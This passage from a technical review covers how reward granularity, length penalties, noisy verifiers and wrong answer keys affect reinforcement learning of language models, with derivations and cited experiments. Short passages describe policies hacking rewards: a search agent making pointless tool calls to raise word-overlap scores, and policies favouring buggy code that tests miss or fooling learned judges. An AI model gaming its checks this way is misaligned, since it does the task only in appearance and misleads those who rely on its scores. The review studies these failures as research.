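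A large increase in ties does seem to hurt training somewhat. When the weaker judge assessed all the criteria in one call, the tie rate for Qwen3-1.7B on science questions rose from 26% to 64%, and a third of the groups became uniform. The policy's score fell from 0.516 to 0.494 on RaR-Science and from 0.558 to 0.547 on ResearchQA. Judging the criteria together also generally made the verdicts less accurate, so ties may not explain the whole drop.

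Developers can also get more grades by splitting a vague criterion into several precise ones, each marked true or false. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites work suggesting that small judges need such precision more than large ones do.

### Where finer grades did not help

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, found a large advantage for a coarser scale. Their policy was learning to judge solutions to coding problems. It rated one right and one wrong solution to a problem, and its reward depended on the size and direction of the gap between its ratings. It rated the right solution higher in 56% of attempts when it could choose only −2, −1, 1 or 2, but in 37% when it could use any whole number from 0 to 10. The difference was smaller on mathematics problems, which it had not trained on, at 53% with the coarser scale and 50% with the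 finer one.

Garg and colleagues think that the finer scale gave too many small partial rewards, which weakened the gradient. But changing the scale also changed what the policy had to write. Guessing between the two solutions would be right half the time, so a score of 37% suggests that the policy often rated both the same, which counted as a failure. With the finer scale, the policy judged 85% of problems correctly at least once in 16 attempts, against 83% with the coarser scale. The coarser scale thus made the policy more consistent without increasing the share of problems it could judge correctly. The comparison has no repeat runs.

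The number of grades made almost no difference when Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to click on the right part of a screen, in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*. The finer rewards depended on how far the click fell inside or outside the target. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 65.1% with two grades, 65.2% with four, 65.2% with six and 64.8% with eight. There was little room for a difference, since reinforcement learning improved their final 3-billion-parameter model by only 2 points on average.

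They also tried a continuous reward, which fell gradually from 1 as the click moved away from the target, and found that it gave a weak training signal. Low reward variance may explain this. About half of the missed clicks landed within a tenth of the maximum possible distance from the target, so they would have earned more than 0.9, compared with 1 for a hit.

In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy to use search and calculation tools. One version earned a reward only for an exact match with the reference answer, and the other earned partial credit for overlapping words. Their exact-match scores averaged 48.0 and 48.2 across five tests. Partial credit helped with factual questions, raising the score from 21.1 to 22.9 on MuSiQue, where answers require several searches. It lowered scores on the two numerical tests, where an answer can share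 most of its text with the reference and still be wrong because of one digit or a minus sign. The method uses a trained value estimate instead of GRPO's group average, so identical rewards within a group don't automatically cancel out.

In *R3S* (2026), the reward for translating a mathematics problem depended on whether a model could still solve it in the new language. A two-grade reward, which required only one successful attempt, led to an average score of 47.4% on a multilingual mathematics test. A three-grade reward, which gave half marks when the model solved the translation much less often than the English original, led to 46.8%. The difference is small, but *R3S* reasonably suggests that a few attempts per translation leave the success rate too uncertain to support a finer grade.

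*The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (Sahoo, 2025) reports the largest loss from a graded reward on mathematics. A policy trained mainly on whether its answers were correct solved 40% of 100 school mathematics problems, while one trained on a continuous reward solved 28%. But the continuous reward also favoured longer reasoning, mathematical symbols and text that was predictable to the model, so the comparison mostly tested different goals rather than different numbers of grades. The other reward, though described as binary, had a third grade, because a wrong answer in the right format earned up to 0.2. With one run per reward and 100 test problems, the 12-point gap could be due to chance.

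### How often the policy already succeeds

A pass/fail reward works best when the policy passes about half the time. If it passes with probability $p$, the chance that a group of eight answers is uniform is

$$p^8 + (1-p)^8.$$

A pass/fail mark also carries less information about quality when the pass rate is low. The last column below assumes that quality follows a normal distribution and that the best answers pass.

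| Answers that pass | Groups of eight with no signal | Correlation between mark and quality |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 43% | 0.58 |
| 1% | 92% | 0.27 |

The same figures apply, with passes and failures swapped, to a policy that nearly always passes. A pass/fail reward can therefore become uninformative as training succeeds, and finer grades may become useful again.

*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes an extreme case in which only 21 of 6,000 answers passed under a pass/fail reward. The policy wrote a group of six answers per prompt, so at least 979 of the 1,000 groups had no passing answer and gave it nothing to learn from. Some failed answers met most of the criteria, with rubric scores as high as 0.92 out of 1. Two graded rewards gave 62% of answers a score above zero, and the scores varied within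 most groups.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends binary rewards for tasks that are truly pass/fail if the policy already succeeds sometimes. Otherwise it recommends a continuous reward, as long as the reward measures the real goal. In one of its examples, a search agent was rewarded for overlapping words. This restored differences between scores in groups that had been uniform, but the agent also learned to hack the reward by making pointless tool calls, until training collapsed.

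### When half marks hold the policy back

A policy that rarely succeeds may need partial credit to start learning, but partial credit can also keep it from improving further. Shang and colleagues tested this by adding two constraints, such as starting the answer with a verb, to ordinary prompts. They compared two rewards for training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. One gave 0.5 for each constraint an answer met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

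When one constraint was much easier for the policy at the start, giving half marks could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When the policy met the two constraints about equally often at the start, both rewards tended to work well. Their theorem about stalling on mediocre answers would predict this.

For example, suppose the policy meets the easy constraint 80% of the time and the hard one 5% of the time, independently, so it meets both in 4% of answers. If meeting only one constraint earns half marks, the average reward is 0.425. The 76% of answers that meet only the easy constraint earn 0.5, which is above average, so training reinforces them. If each answer's logit changes in proportion to its probability and its advantage, the total logit increase for these answers is about two and a half times that for the fully correct ones.

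With the all-or-nothing reward, the average reward is 0.04, and an answer that meets only the easy constraint scores below average. But 72% of groups of eight contain no fully correct answer, so the policy learns nothing from them. If the policy met each constraint 40% of the time, 75% of groups would contain at least one fully correct answer.

A large difference in difficulty doesn't always cause stalling. Shang and colleagues also found cases in which the policy quickly learned both constraints with half marks, despite very unequal starting rates, and failed to learn with the all-or-nothing reward. This could happen if the policy learns the constraints as separate skills. Let $e$ and $h$ be the probabilities of meeting the easy and hard constraints, each controlled by its own logit. The gradient for the hard constraint's logit is then

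$$\tfrac{1}{2}h(1-h)\ \text{with half marks}, \qquad e\,h(1-h)\ \text{with all-or-nothing rewards}.$$

Half marks are better than the all-or-nothing reward for learning the hard constraint while $e$ is below one half. Above one half, the all-or-nothing reward is better, but its gradient is at most twice as large, and half marks still push the policy in the right direction. Severe stalling therefore suggests that the constraints compete, so that answers meeting only the easy one displace answers meeting both, or that successes on the hard one are too rare for the policy to sample.

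One compromise is to start with partial credit and switch to all-or-nothing rewards once the policy sometimes succeeds. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this did better than all-or-nothing rewards from the start, for a policy that at first got almost no answers fully correct. Sahoo tried a similar switch, from continuous to hard rewards, and got 33%, the same as when switching the other way. But that policy could already solve some of the problems, and its continuous reward wasn't simply partial credit for progress.

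Graded rewards can also reinforce an answer that has failed completely. In an example from Garg and colleagues, an answer rates the wrong solution slightly above the right one and earns −1. The average for its group is −1.125, so GRPO gives the answer a positive advantage. In one batch from early in training, 18% of answers were failures with positive advantages. A correctly applied right/wrong reward never gives a failure a positive advantage, because no answer can score lower than a wrong one.

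Their remedy is to subtract zero instead of the group's average when that average is negative. For policies trained on coding, this raised accuracy on mathematics from 60.2% to 61.7% but lowered it on coding from 67.1% to 65.5%. The mixed result is understandable, since a less serious failure is only sometimes a step towards success.

### Small gaps are easy to reverse

Developers often penalize long answers by lowering their quality scores. If the quality scores are close together, even a modest penalty can turn a positive advantage into a negative one. Suppose four answers score 0.82, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76, and the best one is also by far the longest. A 10% penalty lowers its score to 0.738 and the group's average from 0.79 to 0.77. Its advantage changes from +0.03 to −0.03. The third answer's advantage changes from −0.01 to +0.01, although its own score hasn't changed.

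If the judge had passed the first two answers and failed the others, the same penalty would have lowered the long answer's reward from 1 to 0.9. The average reward would have been 0.475, and no advantage would have changed sign.

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, measured how often such reversals happen. They took stored groups of 16 answers and applied a published length penalty called GR³, first to the original scores and then to the same scores reduced to two grades. They reduced the scores in four ways, such as passing the top quarter or top half of each group, and averaged the results.

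| Source of the quality scores | Reversed with original scores | Reversed with two grades |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| Judge with a rubric | 18.6% | 0.2% |
| Judge giving one overall score | 11.5% | 0.7% |
| Average | 11.7% | 0.3% |

A reversal isn't necessarily a mistake when two answers are almost equally good, because the penalty is meant to favor the shorter one. To see whether the reversals did harm, Weng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the penalty and corrected only the advantages whose sign had changed. Without corrections, the policy kept about 76% of the quality improvement it would have made with no penalty. With each of three corrections, it kept between 80% and 87%, and its answers were still about 31% to 33% shorter. The reversals therefore seem to account for some of the lost quality.

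They didn't train policies on the two-grade scores, so the experiment doesn't show that coarser rewards would have produced a better policy. It suggests that developers can keep fine-grained scores if they add the length preference later. Their own method calculates the advantages from quality alone, then gives a limited bonus to shorter answers that are already above average. The policy trained this way kept all of the improvement in quality with a similar reduction in length.

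## Training on deliberately corrupted rewards

A verifier that gives pass/fail rewards can make only two kinds of error, giving a wrong answer 1 or a right answer 0. Researchers can therefore add errors at a known rate and measure how many training can tolerate. Some policies improved a great deal with 40% of their rewards reversed, or even with rewards decided by a coin flip, while others scored several points lower because of ordinary mistakes in the answer key. The difference depends largely on whether the errors are random or systematic.

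### When a faulty verifier still points the right way

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model GRPO training on a single prompt whose answers are either right or wrong. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's answers that are wrong. The verifier passes right answers at the true-positive rate (TPR) and wrong ones at the false-positive rate (FPR). The difference between the two rates is Youden's index, $J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that ignores the answer, and negative for one that passes wrong answers more often than right ones.

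The average reward is

$$\bar r=(1-p)\,\text{TPR}+p\,\text{FPR}=\text{TPR}-Jp.$$

Right answers receive on average $Jp$ more than the mean reward $\bar r$, and wrong answers receive $J(1-p)$ less. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma=\sqrt{\bar r(1-\bar r)}$, so the average advantages of right and wrong answers differ by $J/\sigma$.

Now let a single logit $z$ control $p$. A wrong answer moves $z$ by its advantage times $1-p$, and a right answer moves it by its advantage times $-p$. Weighting each kind by how often the policy writes it gives an average push of $-p(1-p)J/\sigma$. A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so with learning rate $\eta$

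$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the direction of learning depends only on the sign of $J$, while the size of $J$ affects the speed. Wrong answers die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. If $J$ is zero, training has no tendency either way.

A verifier that passes 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has $J=0.3$. If half of the policy's answers are right, the average reward is 0.55, with right answers averaging 0.15 above it and wrong ones 0.15 below. But in a single group with four right and four wrong answers, the right ones get more passes than the wrong ones only 71% of the time, the same number 19% of the time and fewer 10% of the time. Training still works because the errors average out over many groups.

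Given one right and one wrong answer, this verifier passes only the right one 42% of the time, passes only the wrong one 12% of the time, and gives both the same mark 46% of the time. Splitting the ties evenly gives an accuracy of 65%, and the general formula for verifiers of this kind is $(1+J)/2$. If ties count as errors, accuracy is 42%, which looks worse than guessing even though training with this verifier moves the policy in the right direction.

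### How much noise slows training

Compared with a perfect verifier, a noisy one trains the policy at a relative speed of

$$J\,\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma}.$$

When half the policy's answers are right, the relative speed is close to $J$, so training with $J=0.5$ takes about twice as long. The slowdown is greater when the policy is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. With the verifier above, the relative speed is 30% when half the answers are right but only 14% when 95% are.

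In this model wrong answers still disappear eventually, so Rad and colleagues describe noise as changing the rate of learning but not its final outcome. The last errors can take very long to remove. If the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is training time. If it never rejects them, the share eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$.

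A KL penalty changes this conclusion. The policy then settles where the push from the reward balances the penalty's pull towards the starting policy. A smaller $J$ weakens the push, so the policy settles closer to where it started. Noise therefore lowers the final accuracy as well as slowing training.

### A test on Python problems

Rad and colleagues tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, reversing the results of the unit tests at chosen rates. They trained for 1,410 steps with no KL penalty, repeated each setting five times, and measured accuracy on 594 other problems, of which the policy solved 12.8% before training. The column of predicted speeds gives the model's values for a prompt that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, with groups of eight answers as in the experiment.

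| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Predicted starting speed | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 61% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 33% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 27% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −8% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The results follow the predicted order, including for the two settings with the same $J$. Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives do more damage than false negatives. In the model, though, this depends on how often the policy succeeds. A policy that usually fails produces many wrong answers that the verifier can pass by mistake, but false negatives would be the greater problem if the policy usually succeeded.

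The model predicts a slow decline at $J=-0.1$, but the policy lost nearly all of its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that its answers grew too long for the token limit. Truncated answers earn zero even if they would have reached the right result, which would have pushed $J$ further below zero.

The experiment also does not show that noisy training eventually catches up, because accuracy was still rising when the runs stopped. The claim that noise leaves the final result unchanged therefore depends on the model.

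### Two assumptions that often fail

The model assumes that the verifier is equally likely to pass any wrong answer, but real test suites tend to miss the same bug every time. Suppose that 5% of a policy's answers are right, 20% contain a bug that the tests always miss, and 75% contain bugs that the tests always catch. The tests pass 90% of right answers. The false-positive rate is 20/95, or 21%, and $J$ is 0.69, well above zero.

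Training nevertheless favours the buggy answers. If each kind of answer has its own logit, the logit of the buggy answers initially rises more than four times as fast as that of the right answers, because the policy writes buggy answers more often and they always pass. As the other wrong answers disappear, the false-positive rate approaches 100% and $J$ falls to −0.1. A value of $J$ measured before training can therefore be falsely reassuring. The same thing happens when a policy learns to fool a learned judge.

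The policy must also already produce some right answers. If $p$ is exactly 1, the equation gives no change, however good the verifier is. Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can strengthen problem-solving methods the policy already uses, but can't create new ones.

### Reversing 40% of the rewards

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reported that training works even with surprisingly noisy rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 maths problems and reversed the rewards for every answer to a randomly chosen share of the problems. With 40% of problems reversed, the policy's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. With 50% reversed, training collapsed.

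Reversing 40% of rewards gives a true-positive rate of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.4, so $J$ is 0.2 and the model predicts slow progress in the right direction. Reversing 50% makes $J$ zero. In practice, 40% noise slowed training surprisingly little, and scores levelled off within 150 steps.

The low starting score may explain part of this. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 41.6% for the same untrained model on the same benchmark with a different prompt. Much of the rise from 5% therefore probably came from the policy learning to format its answers so that the grading program could read them, which requires little information from the reward.

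Lv and colleagues found support for a similar explanation when they stopped checking answers and instead rewarded the policy for using any of 40 phrases common in good solutions, such as "First I need to". Its MATH-500 score peaked at 70.2%, then fell as the policy kept rechecking its work until it reached its length limit. They argue that the model had already learned to reason before reinforcement learning, and that even wrong answers often contain reasoning worth reinforcing. Llama-3.1-8B, which they consider weaker at reasoning, scored lower without reward noise and tolerated noise less well.

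They also found that training tolerated some inaccuracy in learned reward models. A policy trained on open-ended questions with a 75%-accurate reward model did almost as well as one trained with an 85%-accurate model. When GPT-4o compared the two policies on 200 questions, the policy trained with the more accurate model had a net advantage of 4 percentage points. A 65%-accurate reward model produced a clearly worse policy.

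### Gains from wrong and random rewards

Shao and colleagues went further and replaced the true reward entirely. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on several substitute rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
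| A wrong answer that the model itself had favoured | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer placed in the required box | 13.8 |

The gains were much smaller on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data. There the replacement rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and true rewards had a clear advantage. Llama and OLMo policies mostly gained nothing from the wrong or random rewards, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues therefore warn against testing a new reward only on Qwen models.

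### How wrong were the wrong labels?

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the supposedly wrong labels from this experiment and found that many were correct, including 8 of 20 in a first sample. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise the correct answer in a different notation.

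They had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, used a program to compare the labels with these lists, and used GPT-5 to catch equivalent answers that the program had missed. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. Finally, they checked 100 of the remaining labels by hand and found no mistakes by the GPT-5 judge.

Zhu and Kang then trained the same Qwen model on the cleaned set of wrong labels. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct labels, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another competition. These scores were no better than those from rewarding the answer's format alone. So part of the gain that Shao and colleagues had seen came from supposedly wrong labels that were correct, and the rest was no larger than the gain a policy could get from learning the format.

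The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. With half of the labels wrong, the policy lost more than 3 points on MATH-500. A policy can evidently still learn a good deal when half of its labels are wrong, so the effect is less dramatic than the paper's title implies. But these figures contradict the idea that label quality hardly matters.

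Errors made by people did more damage. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found that 372 (62%) needed correction. They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. Those trained on the original version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a corrected test set. These models were far larger than most in other experiments on noisy rewards, so greater size doesn't seem to make labelling errors harmless.

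None of this refutes the results of Lv and colleagues or the coin-flip result. Lv and colleagues reversed rewards at random, whereas a wrong label rewards the same wrong answer each time. The coin-flip rewards don't use labels, so cleaning the labels can't change that result.

### Why a coin flip can help

A coin-flip reward has a $J$ of zero, so the simple model predicts no consistent change. In three experiments with such rewards, Shao and colleagues saw a gain of 21.4 points, Rad and colleagues a gain of 0.6, and Lv and colleagues a collapse. Any reliable gain must come from something the simple model leaves out.

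Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which PPO and GRPO use to limit the credit for changing a token's probability in one update. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.6 can rise to 0.72 before the limit applies, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. They argue that this favours outputs the policy already tends to produce, even if the rewards are random.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes Python code in 65% of its answers, although it can't run the code and has to predict the output itself. It was right in 61% of answers with code and 28% of those without. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping, accuracy no longer improved consistently, and it rose or fell by chance from run to run.

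Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. They prove limits on the direct effect of clipping and conclude that it is too small to provide a useful learning signal. Clipping does make the policy's answers more predictable, which helps if its most common answer is right, but they found that greater predictability alone doesn't guarantee better results. They also saw gains in some Llama and QwQ models of up to 32 billion parameters, so a habit peculiar to Qwen-Math can't be the whole explanation.

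They instead propose a model based on the mismatch between random and true rewards. This mismatch harms a strong policy less. If seven of its eight answers are right, a coin flip rewards 0.5 wrong answers on average, whereas if only two are right, it rewards three wrong answers. But this explains only why random rewards might do less harm. As Shao and colleagues point out, a coin flip also penalises right answers as often as it rewards them.

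Memorisation may partly explain these results. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results to benchmark questions that had leaked into the models' training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces how spurious rewards activate memorised shortcuts inside Qwen. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that a model's existing strength on the task predicted its tolerance of noisy rewards better than contamination alone did.

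Developers can also get much of the gain without training. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its MATH-500 score by 15.0 points. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same researchers, reports a gain of 19.4 points from an irrelevant prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat gains that require no training before anyone credits it with better reasoning, a standard that training on coin-flip rewards barely meets.

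### Random flips and repeated errors

If a verifier reverses rewards at random, a correct answer that fails on one attempt will probably pass on the next. Over many attempts the errors cancel out and leave a weaker signal in the right direction. An error in the answer key doesn't cancel out, because correct answers to that question fail every time. If the policy sometimes gives the key's wrong answer, $J$ is negative for that question, and further training reinforces the error.

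The policy can still improve overall, because what it learns from correctly labelled questions carries over to the others. Suppose a share $\rho$ of the labels is wrong, and each wrong label matches a fraction $f$ of the policy's wrong answers to that question. The average of $J$ over all questions is then

$$(1-\rho)-\rho f.$$

If each wrong label matches a quarter of the wrong answers, the average stays positive until 80% of the labels are wrong. If it matches all of them, the limit is 50%. This calculation assumes, too optimistically, that learning carries over fully between questions, but it shows why a policy can still learn from an answer key that is mostly wrong.

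If the policy never gives the wrong answer in the key, $f$ is zero and all of its answers to that question earn 0, so GRPO learns nothing from them. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared these inactive labels with active ones, which are wrong answers the policy sometimes produces. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems and averaged its scores on six tests. Before this training, the model's average was 24.8.

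| Wrong labels | Score with inactive labels | Score with active labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

With 90% inactive labels, the policy still improved by 11 points despite having only 80 useful problems, but with 90% active labels it ended up worse than it started. At lower percentages, the effects of the two kinds of error differed less than expected from the theory, at least on mathematics. Active labels did more damage on three tests of other subjects, where the average score with half the labels wrong was 49.1 for active labels and 57.2 for inactive ones.

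An inactive label can still do harm. Zhu and Kang replaced the answers with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, which a policy should rarely match, and the trained policy's accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. One possible reason is that GRPO gives a rare success a large advantage, which would be 3.9 for a single accidental match in their groups of 16.

Tolerance of wrong labels also depends on the policy. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced correct labels with the policy's own most frequent wrong answer. In most settings, 30% wrong labels hardly affected test results. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on mathematics and science, but their results worsened with 50% on graph puzzles, which are probably rarer in Qwen's training data. Llama models' results worsened with 50% on mathematics and science.

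On mathematics, Llama's training rewards were almost the same at every noise level, so it evidently learned wrong labels about as easily as right ones. Even its correct answers often came with reasoning that didn't support them. Before reinforcement learning, Rahman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions. With this preparation, it improved during reinforcement learning even when 70% of the labels were wrong. Worked solutions without the extra mathematical text weren't enough at that noise level.

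### Correcting for known errors

If developers know a verifier's error rates, they can try to remove the errors' effect from the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two corrections. The backward correction produces a reward that is right on average, and the usual formula for such a reward is

$$\hat r=\frac{r-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

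For the verifier that passes 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the corrected reward is 2 for a pass and −1.33 for a fail. Right answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. Individual rewards are as unreliable as before, and the gap between a pass and a fail is now 3.3 times as large.

In GRPO, this formula does not change the advantages as long as $J$ is positive, because it only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO's normalisation undoes both. The correction can help with other algorithms, but a larger learning rate could give a similar result there.

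Zhu and Kang tested the other method, the forward correction, and gave it the true error rates, which developers would normally have to estimate. With half the labels wrong, neither this method nor four other modified algorithms beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on all benchmarks. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean labels. On the database queries, policies trained with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected data. The correction assumes that errors occur at random, so it can't identify which questions have a wrong label.

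Yang and colleagues had more success by repairing the labels. They noticed that early in training, the policy's most common answer became more accurate even on wrongly labelled questions. Their method replaces a label with this answer if the answer has become more frequent and has stayed the most common one over time. With half of the labels wrong, it raised the average score from 36.1 to 44.9 for inactive labels and from 35.5 to 41.9 for active ones. With 90% active labels, the run with repaired labels scored only 25.1, about the same as the untrained policy, because the most common answer was no longer reliable.

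### Drawing out ability or extending it

A policy's accuracy can rise because it has learned to solve new problems, or only because it more reliably gives answers it could already find. Researchers try to distinguish the two with pass@k, the share of problems a policy solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

For example, suppose a policy solves one problem in 60% of attempts and another in 10%. Its average chance of solving a problem is 35% with one attempt (pass@1) and about 91% with 16 attempts (pass@16). If training makes it always solve the first problem and never the second, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@16 falls to 50%.

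Zhu and Kang found this pattern in policies trained only on wrong labels, which beat the untrained model on average with one attempt but fell up to 6.1 points behind it with more. Training on clean labels beat every alternative by 4.6 to 16.6 points. The wrong labels therefore drew out some existing ability while making other correct solutions harder to find. Random rewards and rewards for format or stock phrases probably also work mainly by drawing out existing ability, since they contain no information about which answers are right.

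In experiments by Shao and colleagues, every type of reward at first made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write more code. With true rewards, the model later used less code and its answers without code became more accurate, which suggests that it was learning something beyond its old habit of writing code.

Pass@k can't prove that an ability is new, however, because the untrained policy might have solved a problem it failed in $k$ attempts if given a few hundred more. Rad and colleagues' model also predicts that training with even a perfect verifier narrows a policy's range of methods, because the most common correct method gradually displaces the others. They cite earlier work in which training on verified answers raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for large $k$. Zhu and Kang's clean-label policies show no such loss at the values of $k$ they tested.
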